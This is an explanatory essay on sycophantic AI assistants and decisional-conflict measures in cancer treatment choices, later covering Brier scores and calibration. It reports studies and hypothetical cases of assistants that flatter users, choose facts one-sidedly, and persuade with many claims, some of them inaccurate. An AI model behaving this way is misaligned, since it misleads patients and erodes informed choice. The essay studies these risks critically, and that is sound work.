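Rathje, Ye and colleagues ran three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people for *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's views more extreme and people more certain of them. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, people enjoyed the chatbots because the chatbots validated them, and the research had not yet gone through peer review.

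An assistant can have a similar effect without saying anything false. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a rule from examples of number sequences. People whose sycophantic assistant chose examples that fitted the rule they already had in mind were worse at discovering the true rule than people who saw random examples of the true rule, which sometimes contradicted their guess. Among 105 people who used an ordinary GPT model, confidence rose slightly over three rounds, by an average of 5.4 points, though this varied a lot from person to person.

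An assistant could do the same with Brian, who agreed to surgery on the spot. If it told him only facts that favour surgery, such as how often the operation removes all the cancer, he would become surer but still not know about radiotherapy.

A more sycophantic assistant does not always have more effect on people. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people each discuss three contested policies with one of four versions of the same AI model. One version was told to put accuracy before agreement, one to be moderately sycophantic, and one to be strongly sycophantic, while the fourth had no special instructions. How often people changed their opinion did not differ reliably between the versions, and people did not rate the sycophantic versions higher than the one with no special instructions.

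The ordinary version was already quite sycophantic, however. In a separate test, it agreed with users' stated views 72 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for the accurate version. People who used the accurate version were more likely to lose confidence than people who used the ordinary one. Some of that confidence may have been unjustified, but an assistant that corrected it would still score lower on a measure of clarity.

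### How cheap persuasion is

AI models can produce persuasive text quickly. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it in writing with a persuader. AI models shifted people's ratings 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, although the debaters had spent about eight paid hours preparing. The models' replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited an AI to short, slow replies like the debaters', it did no better than debaters they had coached.

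The number of factual claims seems to explain much of this advantage. The unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in how far they shifted people's views. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75 percent, so the inaccurate ones seem to have helped. People's feeling that they had learned a lot was linked as strongly to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones. Someone with that feeling would probably agree more readily with the DCS items about knowing the options.

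These results do not quite show that persuasion takes less effort than balanced discussion, because an AI model could list 37 claims on both sides just as quickly. Most of the extra effort in a balanced discussion falls on the user. Colin, who finds surgery and surveillance almost equally good, has to imagine living with incontinence and decide whether he would mind it more than living with an untreated cancer. He may end up less sure than when he started. An assistant could instead tell him in one sentence that he has clearly thought hard about this and that surgery is right for him.

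Crude persuasion may not work, though. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people rarely adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with bad justifications. An assistant under pressure to raise clarity would therefore have a reason to make its arguments plausible, but not necessarily balanced.

The effects of persuasion also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. If reassurance about a decision faded at the same rate, each minute of persuasion in the ten-minute session would eventually add about 0.7 points of clarity instead of 5. Discussion would then raise clarity more, provided its effect lasted.

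Developers could use this by measuring clarity months later, but that would delay the results, and many users would not reply. Some patients would also have had an operation by then, and their commitment to that choice might keep their conflict scores low whatever the assistant had done.

### What user ratings reward

Developers usually train assistants partly on people's judgements of their replies. They often train a *preference model* to predict which of several replies people would prefer, then adjust the assistant towards replies that this model scores highly. People's ratings of real conversations therefore give some indication of what such training rewards.

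Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude for *disempowerment potential*. A conversation had this potential if it could leave the user with false beliefs, or if the user handed the assistant their value judgements or decisions that depend on their values. Severe cases were rare, with the most common kind occurring in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. They were more common in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health, where people often face preference-sensitive decisions.

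In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs-up more often than average, whether the risk concerned beliefs, values or actions. Ratings were far below average when users had apparently acted on the assistant's suggestions against their own values, and many of these users expressed regret. But ratings were above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Users apparently gave lower ratings when they noticed harm. Brian would probably give a thumbs-up to an assistant that reassured him about surgery, because he would not know what it had left out.

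The ratings do not prove that users liked these conversations because of the disempowerment potential. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and the same users might have rated a more careful reply just as highly. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't.

The same researchers tested more directly what a preference model would encourage. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies to select the best. Selecting from more replies did not reduce the share of disempowering replies among those selected, nor did it increase that share much.

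This result counts against the idea that any optimization for what people like will quickly produce a manipulative assistant. The preference model also rewarded honesty, which may have offset the appeal of telling people what to do. Choosing the best of 32 replies is also fairly weak optimization compared with training a model over many rounds. An assistant trained only to lower DCS scores would not be rewarded for honesty unless its developers added that reward.

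### Following advice without benefiting from it

People act on AI advice often enough for these effects to matter. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 British adults to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about either their hobbies or a problem with their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5 percent of the hobby group. Even among people with the most severe problems, 62 percent said they had followed it.

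Their well-being was no better at that point than that of people who had talked about hobbies. It was temporarily lower just after the conversation, perhaps because problems are less pleasant to talk about. An assistant optimized for how people feel at the end of a session might learn to avoid the difficult parts of a problem for the same reason.

The trial shows that willingness to follow advice is poor evidence that the advice helped, but it does not show that people decided badly. It did not measure decisional conflict or judge the quality of people's choices, and a good career decision may take years to pay off. The advice was rarely unsafe, and only 0.09 percent of GPT-4o's messages were potentially harmful.

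In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked advice from AI models above the most popular advice on Reddit, both overall and for effectiveness. Models that already give good advice could still get worse if developers optimized them for reported clarity.

### Chatbot trials and conflict scores

The most useful evidence would come from trials that give some people a chatbot and measure both decisional conflict and knowledge. Tundealao, Heidt and colleagues (2026) did this in *Development and feasibility testing of a conversational chatbot* with American cancer patients who qualified for genetic testing. Fifteen patients used Alex, a chatbot based on GPT-4 that explained inherited cancer and let them order a test. Another 13 received a letter recommending an appointment with a genetic counsellor.

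| Six months later | Chatbot | Letter |
|---|---|---|
| Decisional conflict (0 to 100) | 33.4 | 53.3 |
| Decision regret (0 to 100) | 17.5 | 37.1 |
| Knowledge (0 to 10) | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| Had a genetic test | 11 of 15 | 1 of 13 |

Patients who used the chatbot reported much less conflict but seemed to know no more than those who didn't, which fits the argument about proxy objectives. However, the trial was far too small to rule out a gain in knowledge. A rough 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in knowledge runs from 1.5 points lower with the chatbot to 1.7 points higher. A typical decision aid would raise scores on this test by about 1.2 points, so the chatbot could have taught patients as much as a decision aid does.

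The difference in conflict also has several possible causes. Most patients in the chatbot group had already taken the test, and none of them turned out to have a variant known to cause cancer. The researchers acknowledge that these reassuring results probably contributed to the lower scores. Having made a decision or received the chatbot's information could also have lowered them.

The researchers also changed Alex's wording after trying it out on patients. An early version asked users whether they wanted testing, and the final version told them it was "highly recommended". Some patients found the early version too forceful, so the researchers added an option to take more time. National guidelines recommend testing for these patients, so a clear recommendation was reasonable. But it could lower decisional conflict without making patients think more carefully, and it would be much harder to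 justify for a preference-sensitive decision like Colin's.

Conventional aids can have equally large effects on conflict. Karschuck and colleagues cite a trial in which a decision aid for men with prostate cancer lowered the average score from 53.0 to 31.2, while the control group's score hardly changed. In *Evaluation of a Decision Aid in Kidney Care Counseling for Older Adults*, ordinary counselling alone lowered patients' scores from 56.6 to 9.9. A company could therefore report that conflict fell by 40 points among its chatbot's users even if the chatbot were no better than a conversation with a nurse.

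In *Impact of a Digital Decision Aid*, a Hong Kong trial of an aid for choosing between types of therapy, decisional conflict fell more with the aid than without it. The differences were reliable for feeling informed, feeling supported and rating the decision as effective, but not for values clarity or uncertainty. People with the aid also had more than twice the odds of being in the later stages of deciding, so some of the fall in conflict could have come from being closer to a choice. They were no more satisfied with their decision than the control group.

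Extra automated contact does not always lower scores further. In *Previsit Preparation for Shared Decision-Making in Lung Cancer Screening in Primary Care*, the median score fell from 40 to 0 among people who received a paper aid, and from 50 to 20 among people who also received automated text messages. The groups were small, and the decreases did not differ reliably.

### Optimizing without training

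There is little sign that developers train assistants on the DCS or the SURE test, so the argument is mostly a warning about what could happen if they did. But a score can shape an assistant without any training. Suppose a hospital writes ten sets of instructions for its chatbot, tries each on a few hundred patients and keeps the set that produces the lowest average conflict score. If one set makes the chatbot more reassuring about whatever the patient prefers, the hospital may well choose it for what look like good scientific reasons.

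Another objection is that most of the evidence concerns other signals, such as a thumbs-up, which records that a user liked a conversation, not that he feels clear about a choice. Colin might be annoyed with an assistant that kept asking how he would cope with incontinence and still find that it had helped him decide. He might also enjoy a flattering conversation and remain undecided.

This is a gap in the evidence. Naveed and Fain found that the accurate assistant did worse than the ordinary one on both satisfaction and confidence, which suggests that satisfaction and confidence sometimes go together, but their participants were discussing policies, not making choices for themselves. To close the gap, researchers could select one assistant for low DCS scores and another for balanced discussion, randomly assign people facing the same decision to one of them, and compare what people know,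 whether their choices fit their values, and their DCS scores. If the assistant selected for low scores did as well on knowledge and fit, the worry would be much weaker.

### Reassurance that is worth having

Perhaps the best objection is that reassurance can be good for people. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025), a theoretical paper on sycophancy, accepts that flattering feedback can provide emotional support in the short term, but warns of overconfidence and dependency later. AI conversations may also help with personal problems. In *The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda* (2025), Vowels, Vowels and colleagues gave 130 people a session with a relationship chatbot and 128 people a writing task about a conflict. They report improvements on 13 of 14 outcomes, including relationship satisfaction.

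Some reassurance is also true. Hearing that there is time to decide can calm a frightened man with early prostate cancer and keep him from rushing into treatment, and Colin could benefit from hearing that both his options are good. The division between discussion and persuasion in the ten-minute session is too simple for these cases, because a single reassuring sentence can improve both the score and the decision.

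Reassurance is a problem when the assistant would have given it whatever the facts were. Naveed and Fain tested for this by comparing a model's answers to two accounts of the same quarrel, one from each side. If the model tells both people that they are not at fault, neither can rely on its verdict.

Developers could adapt this test for decisions about treatment. They would describe Colin to the assistant twice, with the same cancer, worries and values, but leaning towards surgery in one version and surveillance in the other. The assistant would pass if it told Colin in both cases that he had two reasonable options, and fail if it told him each time that he had clearly made the right choice, even though both versions of him might then report very little conflict.

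## Scoring confidence against what turns out to be true

A patient who strongly agrees that he feels sure is reporting a feeling, which nobody can show to be wrong, but if he says he is 95 percent sure that radiotherapy cannot cure his cancer, a researcher can check whether he is right. In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) review ways of measuring how well people judge their own thinking. They point out that a confidence rating of "4" means little outside the experiment that used it, whereas a researcher can compare a rating of 0.7 with how often the person is right.

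Checking many statements of confidence against the facts shows a person's calibration, which is how closely their stated confidence matches how often they are right, and their discrimination, which is how much more confident they are when right than when wrong. A single overall rating, such as how informed someone feels, cannot separate the two. If a patient's rating is far above their test score, they may tend to give high ratings, or they may be unable to tell which of their beliefs are wrong.

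### The Brier score

The usual way to score probabilities is the Brier score, the average squared gap between what a person stated and what turned out to be true:

Brier score = average of (*f* − *c*)²

Here *f* is the stated probability that an answer is right, and *c* is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score runs from 0 (perfect) to 1. Someone who always says "50 percent" gets 0.25, regardless of how much they know.

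The score rewards honesty. Suppose Derek thinks there is a 70 percent chance that his answer to a question is right. If he says so, he can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If he claims to be certain, he can expect 0.30, and if he modestly says 50 percent, 0.25. In general, if he believes the probability is *p* and states *f*,

expected score = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

What he says doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero only if he states what he believes. Statisticians call a rule with this property a *proper scoring rule*. The unsquared gap between *f* and *c* is not a proper scoring rule. Derek could expect a gap of 0.42 if he was honest and 0.30 if he claimed to be certain, so he would score better by exaggerating.

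A proper scoring rule gives people a reason to report their beliefs honestly, but it can't make those beliefs correct. Brian, who agreed to surgery on the spot, could honestly say he is 95 percent sure that waiting a few months would be dangerous. If he were wrong, he would score 0.90 on that question, close to the worst possible.

### Three people who know the same amount

Jack, Keith and Leo each answer ten multiple-choice questions about prostate cancer treatments, with four options per question, and state how likely each answer is to be right. Each man gets six right. Jack says 60 percent every time, and Keith always says 95 percent. Leo says 90 percent for his right answers and 30 percent for his wrong ones.

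The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = outcome variance + calibration error − resolution

*Outcome variance* is the share of right answers multiplied by the share of wrong ones, or 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for all three men. To find the other parts, a researcher groups a person's answers by the confidence he stated. *Calibration error* is the average squared gap between the stated confidence in each group and the share of its answers that are right. *Resolution*, a measure of discrimination, is the average squared gap between the share right in each group and the share right overall. Both averages give larger groups more weight.

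| | Stated confidence | Outcome variance | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | 60% throughout | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Keith | 95% throughout | 0.24 | 0.1225 | 0 | 0.3625 |
| Leo | 90% when right, 30% when wrong | 0.24 | 0.042 | 0.24 | 0.042 |

The three men would get the same mark on a knowledge test, and Keith would probably get the best DCS score for feeling informed. But Leo is in a much better position to decide than the other two, because he knows which four things to ask his doctor about. Jack is perfectly calibrated and knows that he has made about four mistakes, but he does not know which answers are wrong. Keith does not suspect that he has made so many mistakes.

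A person can discriminate well between right and wrong answers and still get a poor total score. Fleming and Lau describe a woman who also gets 60 percent of her answers right, and who states 90 percent confidence for the right ones and 80 percent for the wrong ones. Her Brier score is 0.262, slightly worse than Jack's. By Fleming and Lau's formula, her resolution is already as high as it can be, because her ratings separate every right answer from every wrong one, although they suggest that more varied ratings could raise it. Only her calibration could improve, mainly if she lowered her 80 percent ratings. Researchers should therefore report the parts of the score as well as the total.

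### What meta-d′ adds

Discrimination depends partly on how hard the questions are, because people usually judge their own answers better on easy tasks. A decision aid that taught patients a lot could therefore raise the AUC (the chance that a right answer received a higher confidence rating than a wrong one) without making them any better at noticing their mistakes.

In a task with two possible answers, such as whether a cell is cancerous, *d′* measures how well a person can tell the two apart, relative to the random noise in his judgement. *Meta-d′* is the *d′* that someone with perfect insight into his own answers would have needed to produce the same confidence ratings. If a person's *d′* is 2 and his meta-d′ is 1.4, the ratio of meta-d′ to *d′* is 0.7, which means that he loses 30 percent of the evidence behind his answers when he rates his confidence. Fleming and Lau consider meta-d′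 the best available measure of sensitivity to one's own mistakes. It is less affected than simple correlations by a person's general tendency to give high ratings.

Meta-d′ is poorly suited to patients because it works best with many answers to two-choice questions of similar difficulty, and facts about a treatment are few and varied. Even laboratory studies can collect too few answers. In *Metacognitive ability predicts learning cue-stimulus associations in the absence of external feedback*, researchers sorted each person's answers into 24 categories and had to fill gaps artificially because 45 of the 65 participants had at least one empty category.

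*Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* gives a much simpler measure of discrimination, average confidence when right minus average confidence when wrong. The difference is 60 points for Leo and 0 for Jack and Keith. It is only 10 for the woman in Fleming and Lau's example, so the measure understates the insight of people who use a narrow part of the scale.

### Facts and later experience

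In a preference-sensitive decision, no one can look up which option was best, so researchers must score a patient's confidence against something else, such as facts about the options, the patient's later experience, or whether the patient keeps to the choice.

Confidence about facts is the easiest to score because the answers can be checked immediately. A fixed list of questions can also reveal gaps that a general rating misses. If a researcher asks Brian how radiotherapy compares with surgery, he has to say how sure he is about a treatment he had not thought about. But someone has to choose the facts, and confidence in them covers only part of the decision. Brian could learn every fact on the list and still accept the surgeon's recommendation without asking himself which outcomes he would mind.

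Forecasts of later experience are closer to what matters. Before his operation, Alan could state the probability that loss of sexual function would trouble him a year later. But a single outcome is very weak evidence of how good a forecast was. Suppose that 9 in 100 men have severe incontinence after surgery. One man correctly puts his own risk at 9 percent and another puts his at zero. If neither becomes incontinent, the second man gets the better score. Over many such patients, forecasts of 9 percent would have an average Brier score of 0.082 and forecasts of zero would average 0.090, where lower is better. Only a very large study could detect that difference.

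A patient also learns the outcome of only the treatment he had. Dissonance reduction could make an overly optimistic forecast look accurate, because a man who has committed to surgery may play down its effects when researchers ask about them later.

People may also have little basis for such forecasts. *Confidence in Evaluations and Value-Based Decisions Reflects Variation in Experienced Values* reports that how sure people feel about an evaluation depends on how much their past experiences of the thing have varied. Two of its experiments manipulated that variation, and a third found the same relationship with ordinary foods. Colin has never lived with incontinence, so he lacks the past experience that people have when they judge a familiar food.

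### Confidence in choices between snacks

Psychologists have studied confidence in choices that depend on taste by checking it against people's own valuations. In *Confidence in value-based choice* (De Martino, Fleming and colleagues, 2013), 20 hungry volunteers chose between two snacks at a time, which they could eat later, and rated their confidence in each choice. Afterwards, they bid money for each snack under a procedure designed to make honest bidding the best strategy. The researchers counted a choice as accurate if the volunteer had picked the snack they later bid more for.

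People's choices matched their bids more closely when they were confident. The difference between the bids accounted for only 17.7 percent of the variance in confidence on average. The researchers explain this with a *race model*, in which evidence for each snack builds up unevenly until one reaches a threshold. In this model, confidence is the winner's lead at that moment. That lead can vary each time someone chooses between the same two snacks, and confidence varies with it.

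Each pair came up twice, and people reversed 14.7 percent of their choices. They had been much less confident in the choices they later reversed, with an average rating of 211 on the experiment's own scale, compared with 340 for the choices they kept. The difference in confidence remained after the researchers accounted for the difference between the bids.

Folke, Jacobsen and colleagues (2017), in *Explicit representation of confidence informs future value-based decisions*, also found that people changed their minds more often when their confidence was low. The effect was greatest among people whose confidence was a better guide to their choices. People's choices were also more consistent with each other when they were confident. They were less likely, for example, to prefer crisps to nuts and nuts to raisins, but raisins to crisps.

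These experiments are good evidence that confidence in a choice carries information about preferences. However, "accuracy" in them means agreement with the person's own valuations. In *An Empirical Test of the Role of Value Certainty in Decision Making*, Lee and Coricelli (2020) put "consistency" in brackets after "accuracy", and add that both consistency and confidence depend on how certain people are of each option's value. De Martino and colleagues' volunteers also made their bids after their choices, so choosing a snack could have made some of them value it more. The most important difference from treatment decisions is that people already know what snacks taste like, but not what living with a treatment will be like.

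### A forecast that persuasion can make come true

The findings on reversals suggest a third thing to score, the patient's prediction of whether he will stick with his decision. The DCS item "I expect to stick with my decision" could ask for a probability, and a researcher could check a few months later whether he had, without needing anyone else to judge his values.

An adviser can improve patients' Brier scores by making them more likely to stick to a choice, even if they learn nothing. Suppose that 100 men lean towards surgery after an ordinary consultation. Each says there is a 60 percent chance that he will go through with it, and 60 do. Another 100 men talk to an assistant that tells them surgery is clearly right for them. Each says there is a 95 percent chance, and 95 go through with it. The average Brier score is 0.24 in the first group and 0.0475 in the second. Calibration error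 is zero in both groups, so the whole improvement comes from lower outcome variance, because the assistant has made the men's behaviour easier to predict.

Laboratory evidence supports the idea that confidence itself can keep people from changing their minds. *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias* reports an experiment in which researchers altered a visual display to make people slightly more confident but no more accurate. People whose confidence rose more changed their minds less often (correlation −0.69). *Neural Mechanisms Underlying Metacognitive Processes in Sequential Decision-Making* found that high confidence in a wrong first answer made people persist in it, while low confidence helped them correct it.

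A patient's forecast that he will stick with surgery also becomes trivial once he has had the operation, because it is irreversible. Such forecasts are still worth collecting, since a man who gives himself a 55 percent chance of going ahead probably needs another conversation. But they are a poor measure of whether an assistant helped.

### Whether people can learn to be calibrated

People who learned from an assistant to state their confidence accurately might carry the skill into their own decisions, but such training is hard to provide. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reviews earlier programmes, which mostly combined expert teaching with personal feedback and often needed 100 or more judgements to estimate how miscalibrated someone was. Telling people after each judgement whether they were right did not improve calibration, and neither did proper scoring rules.

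The same paper reports an experiment in which 300 novices judged the probability that white blood cells in images were cancerous. They made 100 judgements with feedback, practised while seeing an AI's predictions, and then made 120 judgements alone. Each person's Brier score in the last stage set their chance of winning a $4 bonus. The AI was right 94 percent of the time. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy. Another saw corrected probabilities, which were mostly close to 0 or 100 percent, and a third saw only its classifications.

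Only the group that saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Its calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041, while the other groups' errors hardly changed. Accuracy rose by 3 to 4 percentage points in all three groups, with no reliable difference between them. The cautious group's resolution also rose a little, but not reliably more than the others'. This group seems mainly to have learned to give less extreme answers, rather than to recognize which cells were difficult.

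The result is awkward for anyone designing a reflection assistant, because people learned nothing about calibration from the probabilities that best described the AI's accuracy. The paper also cites 2025 work by Li and colleagues, in which people's confidence moved towards the average confidence of the AI they worked with and stayed there. Most had started out overconfident, and the shift made them worse calibrated.

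These results don't show that calibration carries over to other subjects, since the participants took their final test on the same kind of image. A habit of answering more cautiously would help on a new subject only if the person was overconfident about it too. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, people on average underestimated their test scores, so such a habit would have made their estimates worse. Measuring patients' confidence about the facts of their own decision is safer than assuming that a course on cell images or general knowledge has prepared them for it.

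### Why studies of AI help need a comparison

*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) reports that, in one study, confidence was a weaker guide to performance among people who had asked an AI for advice. In another study, merely seeing advice had no such effect. The researchers infer that choosing to rely on the advice is what makes confidence a weaker guide. But people who ask for advice may already have been less able to judge their own answers. Each participant also completed only four tasks, so the researchers had to pool answers from different people.

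*The AI Memory Gap* (2025) scored people's confidence about whether an idea was their own or an AI's. The correlation between confidence and being right was only about 0.23 when people had worked entirely alone or with AI throughout, and it was weaker still when they had used AI for only part of the work. So if a chatbot suggests to Colin, in a conversation about his values, that peace of mind matters most to him, he may later be quite sure that he thought of it himself.

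Interpreting overconfidence among AI users requires a comparison group without AI. In the ChatGPT experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, people without ChatGPT overestimated their scores by about as much as people with it. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) summarizes these experiments as showing that AI improves performance but widens the gap between how well people do and how well they think they do. The comparison does not support the claim about a wider gap.

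### A before-and-after protocol

Researchers could test a reflection assistant in the following way:

1. Before the study, clinicians and patients agree on about 20 facts that nearly anyone facing the decision would need. They cover every reasonable option and at least one serious harm of each. The researchers turn them into multiple-choice questions and divide them into two sets of equal difficulty.
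2. Each patient answers one set and states, for each answer, the probability that it is right.
3. The researchers randomly assign patients to the assistant or to a good leaflet.
4. Before patients choose a treatment, they answer the other set in the same way, without the assistant or the leaflet in front of them. Half the patients get the sets in the opposite order.
5. The researchers report the change in average confidence beside the change in accuracy for each group, along with average confidence in right and wrong answers. They report DCS scores separately.

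Using two sets of questions stops patients from looking up the answers to ones they have already seen. The first set may still prompt them to think about treatments they had overlooked, but it will do so in both groups.

Suppose that three different assistants go through this test, and that each group of patients starts with 45 percent of answers right and an average confidence of 65 percent:

| Assistant | Accuracy afterwards | Confidence afterwards | Overconfidence afterwards |
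|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 65% | 75% | 10 points |
| Reassuring | 47% | 85% | 38 points |
| Sobering | 60% | 60% | 0 points |

The reassuring assistant would probably score best on the DCS subscale for feeling informed, and the sobering one worst. Comparing the changes in confidence and accuracy shows that the reassuring assistant raised confidence by 20 points but accuracy by only 2. The sobering assistant taught people a good deal while making them less sure, and a measure of clarity would count that loss of confidence as harm.

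Reducing overconfidence should not become the only target either. An assistant that taught users nothing and only lowered their confidence to 45 percent by making them doubt themselves would also bring the gap to zero. Its users would resemble Jack but know less. The informative assistant is clearly better, even though it leaves a gap of 10 points. For the same reason, developers who adjust an assistant to do well on these questions should test it on facts they did not use for the adjustment. Otherwise, it may learn to drill patients on 20 facts and neglect the rest.

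### Burden, numbers and short tests

Two sets of ten questions, each with a probability, are a lot to ask of someone who has just learned he has cancer. Because the protocol evaluates the assistant, a hospital would need to ask only a sample of patients. Researchers could also give each patient five random questions from each set and still estimate the group's averages. In ordinary care, a clinician could ask about three or four facts and discuss any that the patient feels sure about but gets wrong.

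Some patients will find percentages difficult. Even after brief instruction in probability, the novices who judged blood cells gave answers of at most 10 or at least 90 percent almost half the time, though they were right on only about 70 percent of the images. Some novices spread their answers across the scale, while others kept to a few extreme values. It may help to ask, "If you felt this sure about ten answers, how many would be right?" Patients who can't manage this could choose between "guessing", "fairly sure" and "certain". Researchers could still use these ratings to measure discrimination, which depends only on their order, but could not measure calibration directly.

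Short tests are a more serious problem for judging individuals. With only ten questions, luck could easily make a man's apparent overconfidence 20 points too high or too low. Resolution is even less reliable. If he states a different percentage for each of his ten answers, each group contains only one answer, and his resolution comes out as perfect even if he chose the percentages at random. Researchers should pool answers across patients and sort them into a few broad bands of confidence.

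The AUC cannot be calculated for someone who gets every question right or every question wrong. *Designing Against Deskilling* used a six-question test and excluded 303 of its 704 participants from the analysis for this reason. An aid that taught patients well would increase the number of perfect scores, so a study that dropped those patients would lose its best results. Average confidence and accuracy are cruder measures, but researchers can calculate them for everyone.

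### Values have no answer key

No version of this protocol can score whether Colin is right to dread incontinence as much as an untreated cancer. Researchers could check whether his choice fits what he says matters to him, as De Martino and colleagues checked choices against bids. But an assistant could change both his choice and what he says matters. If it persuaded Colin that he cares most about being rid of the cancer, he would say so, choose surgery and appear consistent.

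If he wrote down his hopes and fears before talking to the assistant, an interviewer could at least compare them with his later answers. A change would not prove manipulation, since people often discover what matters to them by learning what the options involve. The interviewer could ask him why he had changed his mind. He might say that reading how men cope with incontinence had made it less frightening, or he might be able to say only that the assistant seemed to understand him.
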